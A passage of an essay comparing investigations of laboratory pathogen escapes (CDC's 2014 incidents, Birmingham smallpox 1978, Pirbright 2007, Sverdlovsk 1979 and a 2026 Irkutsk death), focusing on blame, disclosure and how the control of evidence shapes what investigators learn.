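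The Ebola report is the best of the three as a post-mortem. CDC named two overriding causes, the lack of an approved written study plan and a workflow that did not allow for human error. Its investigators mentioned the staff's "inattentiveness", but they also asked what the technicians could see, and recommended coloured liquids and containers of different shapes. Unlike the anthrax and influenza reports, the Ebola report does not call for "personnel action" against staff.

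### Discipline and Congress

Frieden said at the July press conference that he was angry, and announced discipline for anyone who had knowingly violated protocols or failed to report an incident. This was broadly consistent with Reason's and Marx's approaches, since it spared honest mistakes. But the anthrax report, published the same day, promised "appropriate personnel action" for people who "contributed to or were in a position to prevent this incident". That covers anyone who made an honest mistake, and probably their supervisors. Five days later, Frieden repeated this broader promise to Congress and extended it to people who had not reported properly. In the same testimony, he called for openness and said that future reports of problems might be a sign of a better safety culture.

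ISHN recorded that Frieden also said at the press conference that he could think of "no valid explanation" for the delay over the influenza sample. His investigators found several in the next five weeks. He had announced the discipline when the influenza investigation was only beginning, so most of the staff probably gave their accounts afterwards. The scientist who could not remember taking a shortcut may have forgotten, but someone who did remember would have had a strong reason not to say so, because Frieden had promised to punish shortcuts taken knowingly. Marx described the same problem in the case of the blood-taker who labelled her tubes in the wrong place.

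None of the three reports names anyone or describes what discipline followed, but the head of the bioterrorism laboratory, Michael Farrell, became publicly known anyway. CDC reassigned him in June, before finishing its investigation, and he resigned in July, as TIME reported. A CDC spokesman called the resignation voluntary and "his decision" (Vence, *CDC Anthrax Researcher Resigns*). Reassigning a manager during an investigation can be a sensible way to keep him from influencing witnesses, but other laboratory heads could still easily conclude that reporting an accident promptly, as his laboratory had done, would not protect them.

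At the House hearing on 16 July 2014, the subcommittee's chairman, Tim Murphy, held up a plastic bag of laboratory plates, because inspectors had found that staff carried anthrax samples in such bags. He asked whether the delay over the influenza sample was a cover-up. Frieden said that CDC had found no evidence of one, and that staff had apparently not recognised the situation as an emergency. Of the two outside witnesses, Sean Kaufman, who trains laboratory staff, said that accepting and controlling human error was among an organisation's hardest tasks, and the chemist Richard Ebright called for an independent regulator. Frieden had said that idea was "certainly worth exploring", according to California Healthline's *CDC Mistakenly Sent Dangerous Pathogens in Five Different Incidents*.

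The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Continuing Concerns with the Federal Select Agent Program* (2016) records a second hearing, held in July 2015. Murphy listed the earlier accidents, added Ebola, and complained that "these incidents keep happening". That was true, and Congress had good reason to ask about it. However, CDC's leaders learned of the Ebola mix-up on the day a scientist discovered it, and the public learned of it a day later, which was the behaviour Frieden had asked for. If Congress criticises an agency for each accident it discloses, the agency has a reason to disclose fewer.

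### What staff told the outside reviewers

Frieden had also asked a group of outside biosafety experts to examine CDC's laboratories. They visited, interviewed staff and ran a survey, mostly in August and September 2014. *Recommendations of the Advisory Committee to the Director Concerning Laboratory Safety* (2015), which presents their findings, reports that a "significant percentage" of staff worried that reporting an incident would have bad consequences for themselves or the agency. Some people in laboratories with the most dangerous organisms feared the regulators, which was reasonable because regulators can refer serious violations for possible fines.

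The group did not give the percentage. It did its survey within weeks of Frieden's announcement, so the results can't show how much of the fear predated it. According to CIDRAP's *Review panel finds CDC weak on lab safety*, CDC responded that the findings described the agency as it had been several months earlier.

The reviewers also described the influenza delay differently from CDC's investigators. They wrote that scientists all along the chain had been concerned about violations of the rules on dangerous organisms, and that none had mentioned similar concerns about safety. The investigators had reported that neither the team leader nor the branch chief thought of those rules at first. Both accounts could be right if the concern came later, perhaps after the press conference. If it came earlier, fear of the regulator may have contributed to the delay without the investigators noticing.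 People may have spoken more freely to outsiders than to CDC's management.

The group recommended that staff face personal consequences only for failing to report. This is more lenient than a just culture, which would still punish recklessness even if it was reported. It is closer to the protection pilots get when they report to NASA. The group also wrote that some scientists felt they had always worked safely but "were swept up in corrective or punitive actions".

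The *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* reported that Frieden agreed in principle with most of the recommendations. CDC's *OADLSS Report of Progress towards Addressing the Recommendations of The Advisory Committee* (October 2015) listed awards for safe laboratories, plans to collect reports of near misses, and a new help desk that accepted anonymous reports. It did not state whether CDC had adopted the rule on punishment. Anonymity protects people from their managers even if the managers promise nothing, but investigators cannot ask an anonymous reporter follow-up questions about what she saw or assumed.

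### Whether the lessons carried over

The bioterrorism laboratory had made almost the same mistake in 2006, when it sent out anthrax samples that it wrongly believed were dead. It then introduced a procedure for checking samples, but only those of anthrax DNA. The 2014 samples contained proteins, so nobody applied the procedure, and the staff involved did not know about the earlier accident. Frieden said that the procedure was appropriate but that the laboratory "didn't go deep enough". Software companies that review each outage separately also risk adopting fixes that are too narrow to prevent similar failures.

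After the anthrax and influenza accidents, Frieden tried to change the whole agency. He stopped all biological material from leaving each of CDC's BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories until a working group had cleared that laboratory. The group had finished reviewing 52 laboratories by October. The Ebola mix-up happened two months later, so it is a fair test of the reforms.

Some of the CDC's new safety measures had worked. The working group had approved the method for killing the Ebola virus, and the staff followed it, though on the wrong tubes. The scientist who noticed the mistake reported it immediately. That prompt report is weak evidence of a change in culture, because the anthrax laboratory had also reported its accident on the day it was discovered. In both cases a person might have been exposed, which everybody knew had to be reported. It had been unclear whether the influenza incident was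 reportable, and the Ebola accident did not test how staff would handle another unclear case.

The Ebola laboratory had not fully adopted other reforms. CDC now required a signed certificate for any material going from high to lower containment, and a second check of critical steps. The laboratory had not completed a certificate for the transfer, and was still installing cameras for the second check. CDC concluded that fully implementing these measures might have made the accident less likely. The certificate alone might not have helped, since the technician believed that the samples were safe. Someone else looking at the tubes would have had a better chance of noticing the labels.

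The clearest failure was in the approval of study plans. In July 2014 CDC called the lack of an approved plan the overriding factor in the anthrax accident and said a new head of laboratory safety would make such approval compulsory. In February 2015 it listed the same gap first among the causes of the Ebola accident and acknowledged that it still did not require approval of overall study plans. The lack of an approved plan in the anthrax case therefore reflected how CDC as a whole worked, not just one laboratory. Frieden had appointed a temporary safety director in July 2014, but the permanent one did not start until September 2015.

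Changes to reporting were also slow. The influenza report had recommended revising the policy on notifying managers as an immediate step, but CDC did not circulate a new flow chart until 20 July 2015, eleven months later. The chart's title again referred to exposures, although nobody had been exposed in the influenza case. That October, CDC was still preparing examples of near misses. By 2018, staff had a central portal for reporting incidents, according to a CDC video (2018).

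CDC had also promised in July 2014 to use its regulatory powers to make laboratories across the country prove that their methods of killing dangerous organisms worked. In May 2015 a private company found live anthrax in a supposedly dead sample it had received from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army laboratory in Utah. Dugway had been sending out such samples for about a decade, and they had reached at least 192 laboratories. Most of this happened before CDC made its promise, so it is not evidence that CDC failed to keep it. Like CDC's bioterrorism laboratory, Dugway had relied on a test for surviving organisms that could miss them.

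## Birmingham 1978 and Pirbright 2007: two British laboratory escapes

Nobody fell ill after CDC's three accidents, and the staff involved could explain what they had done. In Birmingham in 1978, smallpox virus escaped from a university laboratory and killed a woman who worked on the floor above. The investigators never spoke to her or to the head of the laboratory, and experts still disagree about how the virus reached her. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus, which infects cattle and other farm animals, escaped from a research site at Pirbright in Surrey. Investigators published its probable route five weeks after the first case.

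### The smallpox laboratory

Janet Parker, aged 40, was a medical photographer in the anatomy department of Birmingham University's medical school. She fell ill on 11 August 1978, ten months after the world's last natural case of smallpox. Her doctors did not suspect smallpox at first, and she reached hospital only on 24 August. She died on 11 September. Her mother caught the disease from her and recovered. Her father died in quarantine, apparently of a cardiac arrest, according to BBC News' *How smallpox claimed its final victim*.

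The laboratory on the floor below studied smallpox and related viruses for the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate the disease. Its head, Henry Bedson, examined Parker's samples and saw the virus himself. He took his own life in early September, shortly after the government had opened an inquiry. He had been deeply worried about Parker's illness and the reaction of the press and public.

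The microbiologist R. A. Shooter led the inquiry, which began on 30 August and finished before Christmas. According to *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox* (Shooter, 1980), the source was easy to establish. Keith Dumbell, who ran a smallpox laboratory in London, could not distinguish the virus that infected Parker from a strain called Abid. He had sent that strain to Birmingham in May, and staff there had worked with it in late July.

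The laboratory's rules were meant to keep the virus inside one small room by requiring staff to open containers of it only in a safety cabinet and to leave their gowns in the room. When staff described their work step by step to Shooter's team, they said the cabinet was too small, so they did some of the work on the open bench, sometimes with as many as 90 dishes in a session. They said they also walked into the larger outer room in the same gowns and gloves to use equipment there. The laboratory had closed as soon as doctors recognised smallpox, so the investigators could not watch anyone work and depended on the staff for this account.

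Shooter also examined the circumstances in which the laboratory was working. WHO was reducing the number of laboratories that held smallpox, and in 1977 it turned down Bedson's request for his to remain one of them. He agreed to stop by the end of 1978. In May of that year he received 22 more strains, and the pace of work rose, perhaps tenfold, as the staff tried to finish. Bedson had also become head of his department and now rarely supervised the laboratory. A researcher who had started there as a doctoral student said that Bedson had never supervised her work with live smallpox virus. In Hansard (1979), the official record of Parliament, the health secretary, David Ennals, agrees that overwork was a factor.

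Several organisations could have stopped the work. The health department's advisory group on dangerous pathogens approved the laboratory in 1976 after a half-day visit, during which its inspector saw no smallpox work and relied on Bedson's assurances. WHO's inspectors had "considerable reservations" in May 1978, but WHO let the work run to the end of the year and did not tell the health department or the university. The university's own committee on pathogens had not met since February 1977. Bedson chaired that committee, belonged to the national advisory group and was responsible for safety in his laboratory, so the system relied on the same busy man at three levels. Four of the six members of Shooter's inquiry also belonged to the advisory group, though the inquiry did criticise the group's decision.

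Parker's lack of recent smallpox vaccination contributed to her infection, whichever way the virus had travelled. She was last vaccinated in 1966 and joined the anatomy department in 1975. The university had decided in 1973 to offer vaccination to everyone in the medical school, but staff in the department could not recall any offer.

### How the virus reached Parker

Shooter thought that the virus had most probably travelled up a pipe shaft from the outer laboratory to a room above it. Parker made outside telephone calls from that room several times a day that summer. On 25 July she placed an unusually large number of orders because her department's accounting year was about to end. Staff had handled the Abid strain that day and the day before. When the investigators released tracer particles in the laboratory, some reached the telephone room.

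Infection on 25 July fits the dates only loosely, because Parker fell ill 17 days later, the longest incubation period that Shooter gives, and most people fall ill after 10 to 12 days. But the laboratory also handled the strain on 28 July and 1 August, when Parker was still using the telephone daily.

Shooter and later writers have considered four main routes.

| Possible route | What supports it | What counts against it |
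|---|---|---|
| Up the duct to the telephone room | Tracer particles reached the room, and Parker was its main user | Nobody had proved that smallpox could spread through the air from laboratory cultures |
| On a colleague's hands or clothes | Someone who often visited the outer laboratory, and did not wash afterwards, called on Parker in late July | Too much time had passed to establish whether the person had come straight from the laboratory |
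| Through the air in the corridor outside the laboratory | Tracer particles reached the corridor, and Parker may have gone there | Many other people used it, some of them unvaccinated |
| In the laboratory itself | A visit would explain why only Parker fell ill | Nobody reported a visit at the time |

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work in Britain, prosecuted the university under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. In court, the university's expert witnesses argued that the laboratory had handled far too little virus for the duct theory to be right. They calculated that it would have taken 20,000 years for even one particle to reach the telephone room.

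Three of these experts already had connections to the case. Dumbell had supplied the strain and matched it to Parker's infection. Kevin McCarthy had isolated the virus from her samples, and Allan Downie had inspected the laboratory in 1966 and found its precautions satisfactory. So few people had worked with smallpox that either side would have struggled to find an expert without such connections.

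Shooter's team saw gaps around the panels that covered the ducts, but a later account attributes them to engineers who fumigated the laboratory after the outbreak. If that is right, the building may have been leakier during the airflow tests than when Parker worked there.

The magistrates dismissed the case in October 1979 and did not publish their reasons. They had to decide whether the university had broken safety law, not how the virus travelled, so the acquittal does not show that they rejected the duct theory. Patrick Jenkin, by then the health secretary, wrote in his foreword to Shooter's report that how the outbreak occurred "remained unexplained".

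In 2018 the microbiologist Mark Pallen proposed another explanation in a book about the outbreak. Mortimer (2018), reviewing the book, writes that someone who had observed the events closely implied to Pallen that Parker had gone into one of the pox laboratories. The first victim of a smallpox escape in London in 1973 had caught the disease that way. Shooter preferred the duct because it could explain why only Parker fell ill, but a visit would explain this more simply. However, Shooter had found no sign that she went in and no reason for her to. The theory also shifts some of the responsibility to Parker, who cannot reply.

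Other researchers still favour airborne spread. MacIntyre, Das and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence of Long-Distance Aerial Convection of Variola Virus*, reviewed 17 smallpox outbreaks and found conclusive evidence in 12 that the virus had spread through the air over a distance. They argue that because Britain had no other smallpox in 1978, Parker probably breathed in virus from the laboratory. The lack of other cases is good evidence that the virus came from the laboratory, but it gives little indication of how it reached her. Both they and Shooter cite a German hospital where smallpox spread between floors in 1970, but the source there was a patient, not laboratory cultures.

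### Missing witnesses and a pending trial

Only Parker knew everywhere she had been in late July. When she reached hospital she was too weak to stand unaided, and she died 12 days after the government appointed Shooter. Asking her whether she had ever gone into the laboratory might have settled the disagreement between Shooter and Pallen, though she might have hesitated to answer if she had gone in without permission.

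In June 1978 Bedson wrote to WHO that the scale of the work had been declining since 1973, but Shooter found that it had grown. Shooter could not ask him what he had meant, why he had made his decisions, or whether he knew how his staff were working. The only committee to question Bedson was a local one that met once, on 28 August, and he was one of its five members. Its report recorded no unusual incident and no recent change in the nature of the work.

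The laboratory's records could not make up for the missing witnesses. Shooter thought that neither the duct nor the colleague could have delivered a large dose of virus unless there had been an accident that nobody recognised or remembered. The department kept proper records of injuries to staff but none of spills. In 1977 someone dropped a tray of vaccinia, the virus used in the smallpox vaccine, and reported it to Bedson, but the investigators could find no record of this. A spill of smallpox virus in July 1978 might also have gone unrecorded.

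The university had also missed an earlier chance to learn. In February 1966 a photographer who worked in the same studio fell ill with a milder form of smallpox, and 73 people caught it in the outbreak that followed. The laboratory had been growing that form of the virus the week before. Its head asked Downie and another outside expert to check the precautions, but nobody held a formal inquiry into how the photographer had caught the disease. An American observer noted at the time that nobody had investigated the ventilation. By 1978 Shooter could say only that the laboratory was the likely source of the 1966 outbreak.

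The prosecution probably did little to stop staff from talking to Shooter, because HSE did not announce it until December 1978, when he had almost finished. But an HSE official had taken a full part in the inquiry as an observer and signed its report. Staff at other laboratories could see that an organisation might hear their account as an investigator and then prosecute. Protected evidence would have kept the two roles separate.

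The trial did delay the report. Ennals's lawyers told him not to publish it while the case was pending. He sent copies to the university, the unions and others, and Clive Jenkins, who led Parker's union, gave his to the press. When MPs discussed the report in January 1979, the Speaker would not let them mention the university's part, although the newspapers had printed the details. Jeff Rooker, a Birmingham MP, complained that a "tinpot prosecution" might end in a £1,000 fine. The official version came out in July 1980, 19 months after Shooter delivered it.

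In January 1979, before the verdict, Ennals announced that laboratories would have to notify the authorities before holding the most dangerous organisms, and that officials would review these laboratories every year. He also planned a licensing system. None of these reforms depended on knowing how the virus had reached Parker. The trial had some value too, since it tested the duct theory more severely than Shooter had, and Pallen later drew on the transcripts.

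### Pirbright: from a pipe to an unpaid bill

On 3 August 2007 officials confirmed foot-and-mouth disease in cattle at Normandy, a village about four miles from Pirbright, where three organisations worked with the virus. The largest was the government-funded Institute for Animal Health. Merial, a neighbouring company, made vaccines, and a small company called Stabilitech worked inside the institute's building.

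The Health and Safety Executive led the investigation this time, and its team was on the site two days after the first case. Its *Initial Report On Potential Biosecurity Breaches At Pirbright* (2007) set out the main lines of inquiry as of 7 August. The strain did not occur in nature, and all three organisations had been working with it. FAO/OIE Reference Laboratory (2007) reported that genetic sequencing had confirmed the match. That laboratory belonged to the institute at Pirbright, so a possible source of the escape was examining the samples, as Dumbell's laboratory had done in the Birmingham case.

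The final report came out on 7 September. It described a probable chain of events:

1. **Waste.** Live virus probably entered the drains from Merial. Merial had treated its waste as required, and the institute was supposed to finish the job at its own plant, according to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007).
2. **Drains.** The pipes had long-term damage. HSE's chief executive, Geoffrey Podger, thought that waste water had leaked out of them and contaminated the soil, as Vetclick's *Leaky Drain Led To Foot And Mouth Outbreak* (2007) reported.
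3. **Rain and building work.** There had been heavy rain, and builders were working on the site, so people and vehicles were moving around on contaminated ground.
4. **Vehicles.** Lorries probably carried contaminated soil off the site between 20 and 25 July, along a lane close to the first infected farm. Podger said that Pirbright had not adequately controlled the movements of people and vehicles, according to The Scientist's *UK identifies foot and mouth source* (2007).

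HSE could not prove every step or be certain which laboratory had released the virus. This mattered less than the uncertainty in Birmingham, because the laboratories shared the drains and the drains needed repair whichever laboratory was responsible.

Blaming a lorry driver who left with mud on the wheels, or blaming Merial, would not have explained why the mud contained virus. The next question was why the drains leaked, and HSE's findings on that concerned the site as a whole. *Health and Safety Executive finds severe failings at the Pirbright laboratory* (Peacock, 2007) lists poor maintenance, monitoring and record keeping among them.

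Journalists helped explain why nobody had mended the pipes. Channel 4 News obtained a July 2004 letter from Merial describing the problems with the drains to Defra, the government department responsible for farming. The environment secretary, Hilary Benn, acknowledged that Merial and the institute had long disagreed about who should pay for the repairs. This account comes from the World Socialist Web Site (2007), which was hostile to the government, but a later official review also discussed Merial's letters about the drains.

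That review, by Bill Callaghan, examined how Britain regulated work on animal diseases. On Pirbright, Callaghan (2007) went beyond the question of who should have paid for the drains to who should have made them pay. Defra licensed the site but also relied on the institute to diagnose foot-and-mouth disease. Callaghan argued that an independent regulator such as HSE, knowing about the letters, would have made sure that the drains worked. He had chaired the commission that oversaw HSE, so he had reason to think well of it, but his point about independence doesn't depend on HSE being the regulator.

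The government asked Brian Spratt, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, for a separate review. Ministers had him delay it so that he could take HSE's evidence into account. Spratt (2007) thanked senior managers at both the institute and Merial for giving his team thorough access and answering its many questions quickly.

The inquiries were quick, but they did not stop the outbreak, because the virus had left the site before they began. A second group of infected farms appeared after HSE had published its final report. By the end of September there had been eight infected premises, and the European Union did not lift its trade restrictions until December. Within five weeks, however, the site's operators knew what to repair, and farmers could read why the repairs were needed.

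### Why Pirbright was easier to investigate

The 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak harmed farmers and their animals, but no people died. HSE did not have to investigate while a family was grieving, and no pending trial delayed its report.

The physical evidence was also better at Pirbright. Investigators in both cases had samples good enough to identify the strain, but at Pirbright they could then examine a damaged pipe, evidence that didn't depend on anyone's memory. At Birmingham, Shooter could show that air moved from the laboratory to the telephone room, but not that it had carried virus on a particular day in July. The rest of the Birmingham investigation depended on establishing where people had walked and what they had touched.

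Pirbright also had several suspects. The organisations could have blamed one another to a stalemate, but their dispute over the drains had produced letters, and Merial's 2004 warning helped its case when it became public. In Birmingham, one man ran the only laboratory involved. He had dealt with WHO personally and did not pass its criticisms on to the university until after Parker's diagnosis. Very little about the decisions was written down outside his laboratory.

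Most of the possible explanations in Birmingham pointed to a person: a technician who worked outside the cabinet, a colleague who did not wash, Parker, or Bedson. Reporters could therefore pursue somebody from the first day. At Pirbright there was no obvious individual to accuse, so managers could give investigators access at less risk to themselves.

### Whether "the system" lets everyone off

Iain Anderson, who had led the inquiry into the much larger foot-and-mouth outbreak of 2001, reviewed the government's handling of the 2007 outbreak. Farmers Weekly's *Poor facilities at Pirbright to blame for foot and mouth outbreak* reports that he called the laboratory "shabby and dilapidated" and thought the outbreak was avoidable. But he found "weaknesses in the total regulatory system, not the failure of one individual", and said Defra's regulator had been "doing his best with limited resources",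 according to the *Sixth Report* of the MPs' Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills.

A farmer who had lost a herd could fairly ask how an outbreak can be avoidable when nobody failed to avoid it. The engineer at GitLab had a second or two to notice his mistake, whereas the people arguing over the drains had about three years to act after Merial's letter. Leaving a known leak unrepaired is much closer to what David Marx called at-risk behaviour than to a slip. In a just culture, an investigator can ask who knew about the leak, what they understood about the danger and whether they had the authority to pay for repairs.

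Anderson's verdict is most useful when it leads to a specific duty for a specific organisation. At Pirbright, two tenants could each say that the other should pay for the drains, and the regulator could say that it had little money. Google requires a single owner for every action item, and the drains had none. An inquiry that blamed "the system" without saying who must maintain the pipes would have left them in disrepair.

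The government did make enforcement more independent. HSE began enforcing animal pathogen rules on Defra's behalf, and it later prosecuted the institute, by then called the Pirbright Institute, for eight breaches of its licence. The institute had failed to assess risks properly, to maintain the air pressure that keeps a virus inside and to keep regulators informed. No virus escaped. The prosecution was the first under rules introduced in 2008, according to 6 Pump Court's *Pascal Bates prosecutes Pirbright Institute for foot and mouth disease controls failures*.

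The institute pleaded guilty and paid a £22,000 fine, so a court can hold an organisation responsible for unsafe conditions without singling out a technician. But The Pirbright Institute states that it reported the breaches itself as soon as it became aware of the problem. Although the fine was small and the court took the guilty plea and a public apology into account, other laboratories could see that an institution which reported itself had still been prosecuted.

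## Sverdlovsk 1979 and Irkutsk 2026: when the state controls the evidence

The Pirbright Institute reported its breaches to a regulator it did not control, and the regulator took it to court. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed dozens of people. Nobody could take that plant to court, because the same state ran the plant, the hospitals, the newspapers and the police. For 13 years, state officials blamed tainted meat. Outside scientists eventually showed, without the army's help, that the anthrax had come from the plant.

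In October 2026 a young woman who worked at a plague institute in the Siberian city of Irkutsk died of pneumonia. The Russian authorities say the institute had no accident. By late October they had not said what caused the pneumonia, and the case remains unresolved.

### The meat story

The Sverdlovsk plant stood in Compound 19, a closed military district. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* describes the plant as a factory for producing anthrax. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and prohibits such work, so explaining the deaths honestly would have meant admitting that it had broken the treaty.

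People usually catch anthrax through the skin, from infected animals, and occasionally by eating infected meat. The inhaled form is so rare in nature that doctors who see it should suspect a human cause. In Sverdlovsk the doctors had to identify the disease themselves, and did so about a week after the first people fell ill, when a pathologist, Faina Abramova, examined one of the dead.

Officials announced that the victims had eaten meat from infected animals. The story was believable because anthrax does occur in livestock in that part of Russia, and the KGB, the Soviet security police, took the hospital records that could have contradicted it. But the city's health workers vaccinated people living near the plant, and its fire crews washed down buildings and trees, measures that did not fit well with an outbreak caused by meat.

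American intelligence agencies suspected the plant, but some Western scientists were less sure. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-standing campaigner against biological weapons, found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1988 Soviet health officials toured the United States to present it in detail.

### Reconstructing the release from outside

In 1992, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, told a newspaper that the military had been responsible for the outbreak. He had run the Communist Party in Sverdlovsk at the time, so he was well placed to know, but he published no evidence. Meselson took a team to the city that summer and returned the next year. The team could not inspect Compound 19, and most of the hospital records were gone, so it worked from evidence that the KGB had missed or had not thought worth taking.

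| Evidence | What it told the team | Why it had survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gravestones | Victims' names, ages and dates of death | Many of the victims lay together in a public cemetery |
| A list of the dead, which officials used for paying compensation | Names and home addresses | Officials kept it apart from the medical files |
| Interviews with families | Where each victim lived and worked, and where they had been in early April | Nobody could confiscate what relatives remembered |
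| Pathologists' notes and tissue samples | How the victims had died | Abramova and her colleague Lev Grinberg hid them, leaving some of the jars in plain view |
| Weather records | The direction of the wind on each day | An airport had kept them as a matter of routine |

The pathologists took the greatest risk. They had kept material from 42 autopsies, and in 1993 they published their findings. The worst damage was in the victims' chests, which meant the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

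The team still had to find out where the victims had been when they did so. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist on the team, led the interviews with families, and the team mapped the victims from their answers. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) published the result in *Science* as *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from the military compound to the southern edge of the city. Beyond the city, sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in villages along the same line, up to about 50 kilometres away.

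The wind had blown along that line on Monday 2 April, two days before the first people fell ill. A few victims had been in the strip only because they were army reservists on a course that began that Monday, which helped establish the date of exposure.

The map separated the two explanations, which the autopsies alone could not do. Contaminated meat should have sickened people who used the same shops or ate at the same table, wherever they worked. Instead, the victims' homes and workplaces lined up with the wind, and so did the dead animals, which had not been eating meat. The team could not explain why it found no children among the known victims, although children must have lived in the strip.

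The number of victims is still uncertain. Soviet reports listed 96 cases. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting*, an American study that used the outbreak to test a warning system for Minneapolis and St Paul, gives 77 confirmed cases and 68 deaths over 43 days. Witnesses estimated about 105 deaths, and one article suggested as many as a thousand. Researchers working from graves and interviews can count only the people they can trace, so their figures are best read as a minimum. A toll of a thousand is much harder to believe, since hundreds more deaths would have left hundreds more families and graves.

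The reconstruction was convincing because the evidence came from people who had no common interest in the answer. An airport's weather log, a widow's memory of her husband's shifts and a farmer's dead sheep were all consistent with the same day and the same line. Meselson was also inclined to believe the official version at first, so he did not set out to find this result.

### What happened inside the plant

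The map showed that the anthrax came from Compound 19 and very probably when it escaped. But it showed nothing inside the compound, and Meselson's team could not tell how the anthrax got out.

Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet biological weapons programme before moving to the United States, gave an account of the cause in his 1999 memoir, *Biohazard*. He wrote that a worker had removed a clogged filter from the plant's exhaust system and left a note saying it needed replacing, but the supervisor did not copy this into the logbook. The next shift checked the logbook, found nothing unusual and started the machines, which ran for several hours before somebody noticed that the filter was missing. *Epidemiological indicators* also gives the missing filter as the cause.

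Alibek was not in Sverdlovsk at the time and was repeating what colleagues had told him. He also dated the accident to the last Friday in March, three days before the date that fits the wind and the reservists. His account may well be right about the filter but wrong about the day, since people often misdate events from 20 years earlier. Nobody outside the programme could check it, because they had no access to the logbook or the people on those two shifts.

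If Alibek's version is true, it is a good start on a second story, because the worker told somebody about the filter and the next shift checked the logbook. A facilitator at Etsy would have asked how crews normally passed on such messages, whether they had run the machines without a filter before, and why the machines could start without one. The answers would have mattered to anybody running similar equipment, including at the Soviet Union's other plants.

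The outside investigation was therefore much better at establishing responsibility than at preventing a repeat. It showed the families where the anthrax came from and gave other governments strong evidence that the Soviet Union had broken a treaty, but an engineer would have learned almost nothing from the map about which procedure to change.

### A death in Irkutsk

The Irkutsk Anti-Plague Research Institute of Siberia and the Far East, which is about a century old, studies plague in a region where wild rodents carry the disease. Darya Shipilova, who was 28, worked there. Alison Young, an American journalist who has covered laboratory accidents for nearly two decades, found that a D.N. Shipilova from the institute had co-authored research involving the plague bacterium earlier that year (*Russia says lab worker didn’t die of plague*, 2026).

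Much of what outsiders know about Shipilova's last days comes from an investigation by People of Baikal, a local news outlet, which the Russian news site Meduza (2026) translated. An anonymous employee of the institute said that Shipilova developed cold symptoms at work, without a fever, and then got worse. She entered the district hospital in Shelekhov, a town just outside Irkutsk, on 29 September and died there on the night of 1 to 2 October. Officials have not explained why she went to that hospital. The reporters thought the most likely reason was that it had treated COVID patients during the pandemic.

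The response was large and quick. Some of these measures come from officials and others only from local media or unnamed sources:

- The hospital in Shelekhov went into quarantine and stopped admitting or discharging patients.
- The authorities traced about 200 people who had been in contact with Shipilova and placed them in quarantine or under observation. Unnamed sources gave more exact figures of 197 contacts, 189 of them in hospital, according to Герцен, in *Смерть сотрудницы противочумного института в Иркутской области*.
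- Four hospitals in Irkutsk, including one for children, closed for three weeks, according to People of Baikal, whose report is the basis of Meduza's *Hospitals in Irkutsk impose quarantines* (2026).
- More than 60 of the institute's staff had to stay isolated inside its building, according to sources quoted in Радио Свобода's *Власти отрицают опасность, но запирают больницы*. The outlet is the Russian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, which the US government funds.
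- Agents of the FSB, Russia's security service, escorted ambulances carrying some of the contacts, according to a local news organisation.
- Anna Popova, Russia's chief public health officer, flew to Irkutsk on the day Shipilova died.

Crews also disinfected Shipilova's block of flats three times. The first crew told residents that a young woman had died from "a deadly virus". When a neighbour asked a member of a later crew what they were spraying for, the woman said cockroaches, although the neighbour said the building had none. The neighbour then watched her pack away a protective suit.

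### What officials said

Rospotrebnadzor, the public health agency that Popova heads, issued most of the official statements. The institute belongs to this agency, so it was speaking about its own laboratory.

| Date | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October | Igor Kobzev, governor of the Irkutsk region | The reason for the hospital's quarantine was "a particularly dangerous infection" |
| 4 October | Rospotrebnadzor | Shipilova had pneumonia of unknown origin |
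| 5 October | Russia, in reply to WHO | The region had recorded no recent case of plague, and about 200 contacts were in quarantine |
| 6 October | Rospotrebnadzor | The situation was calm, and tests on the contacts had found only two cases of COVID-19 and two of rhinovirus, a cause of the common cold |
| 8 October | Kobzev | Shipilova had community-acquired pneumonia, she was vaccinated, and the institute had had no accidents |

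The governor's two statements do not necessarily contradict each other. "Particularly dangerous infection" is a standard Russian category that includes plague, and an official might use it for a suspicion while waiting for tests. Doctors use "community-acquired" for pneumonia that a patient did not catch in hospital. The term does not identify the microbe, and it would cover pneumonia caught in a laboratory.

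The agency's main denial is also narrow. According to the Associated Press (Keaten, 2026, *Official says WHO doesn't know exactly how a lab worker in Russia*), Rospotrebnadzor said that extensive testing had found no evidence that any pathogen Shipilova worked with had caused her illness. That claim is false if she had plague and worked with it, but it does not cover organisms that other people at the institute worked with. WHO also relayed a Russian statement describing the illness as a "typical" acute respiratory viral infection. If the origin is unknown, it is hard to see how anyone knows that the illness was viral.

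VSE42.RU's *Смерть лаборантки напугала Сибирь* (2026) reports Rospotrebnadzor's statement that two commissions had inspected the institute, found no emergencies in the work with pathogens, and concluded that staff had fully followed the safety rules. An honest investigation can reach that conclusion within a week. But Rospotrebnadzor announced only the conclusions, whereas CDC's report on its influenza accident also set out the evidence, so nobody can examine the Irkutsk commissions' findings in the same way.

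### The reports that disappeared

The first news stories were much more definite. On 2 October, Life.ru's *Сотрудница противочумного института умерла от чумы в Приангарье* (2026) reported that an institute employee had died of pneumonic plague, which infects the lungs and can spread from person to person. Life.ru, which receives money from the Russian government, was repeating a report by another outlet, SHOT. The Moscow Times' *Nearly 200 People Under Observation After Irkutsk Lab Worker Dies From Plague* (2026) relied on media reports and a statement by a regional leader.

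Pro-government outlets deleted their reports of plague almost immediately, according to Meduza, and Keaten writes that national state television avoided the subject. The deletions do not show that the reports were true, since several outlets may have repeated one bad source and been right to withdraw the story. But editors normally explain corrections. Deleting the reports without explanation made them look more credible to many readers, and it left the people of Irkutsk to choose between rumours and official statements that explained very little.

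### The broken tube

In the most detailed version of the accident, a test tube broke while Shipilova was working, and she developed severe pneumonia days later. Gefen (2026) reported this version in *Mystery in Siberia*, published by the Israeli news site Ynet, and noted that officials had not confirmed plague. No official has confirmed the broken tube either.

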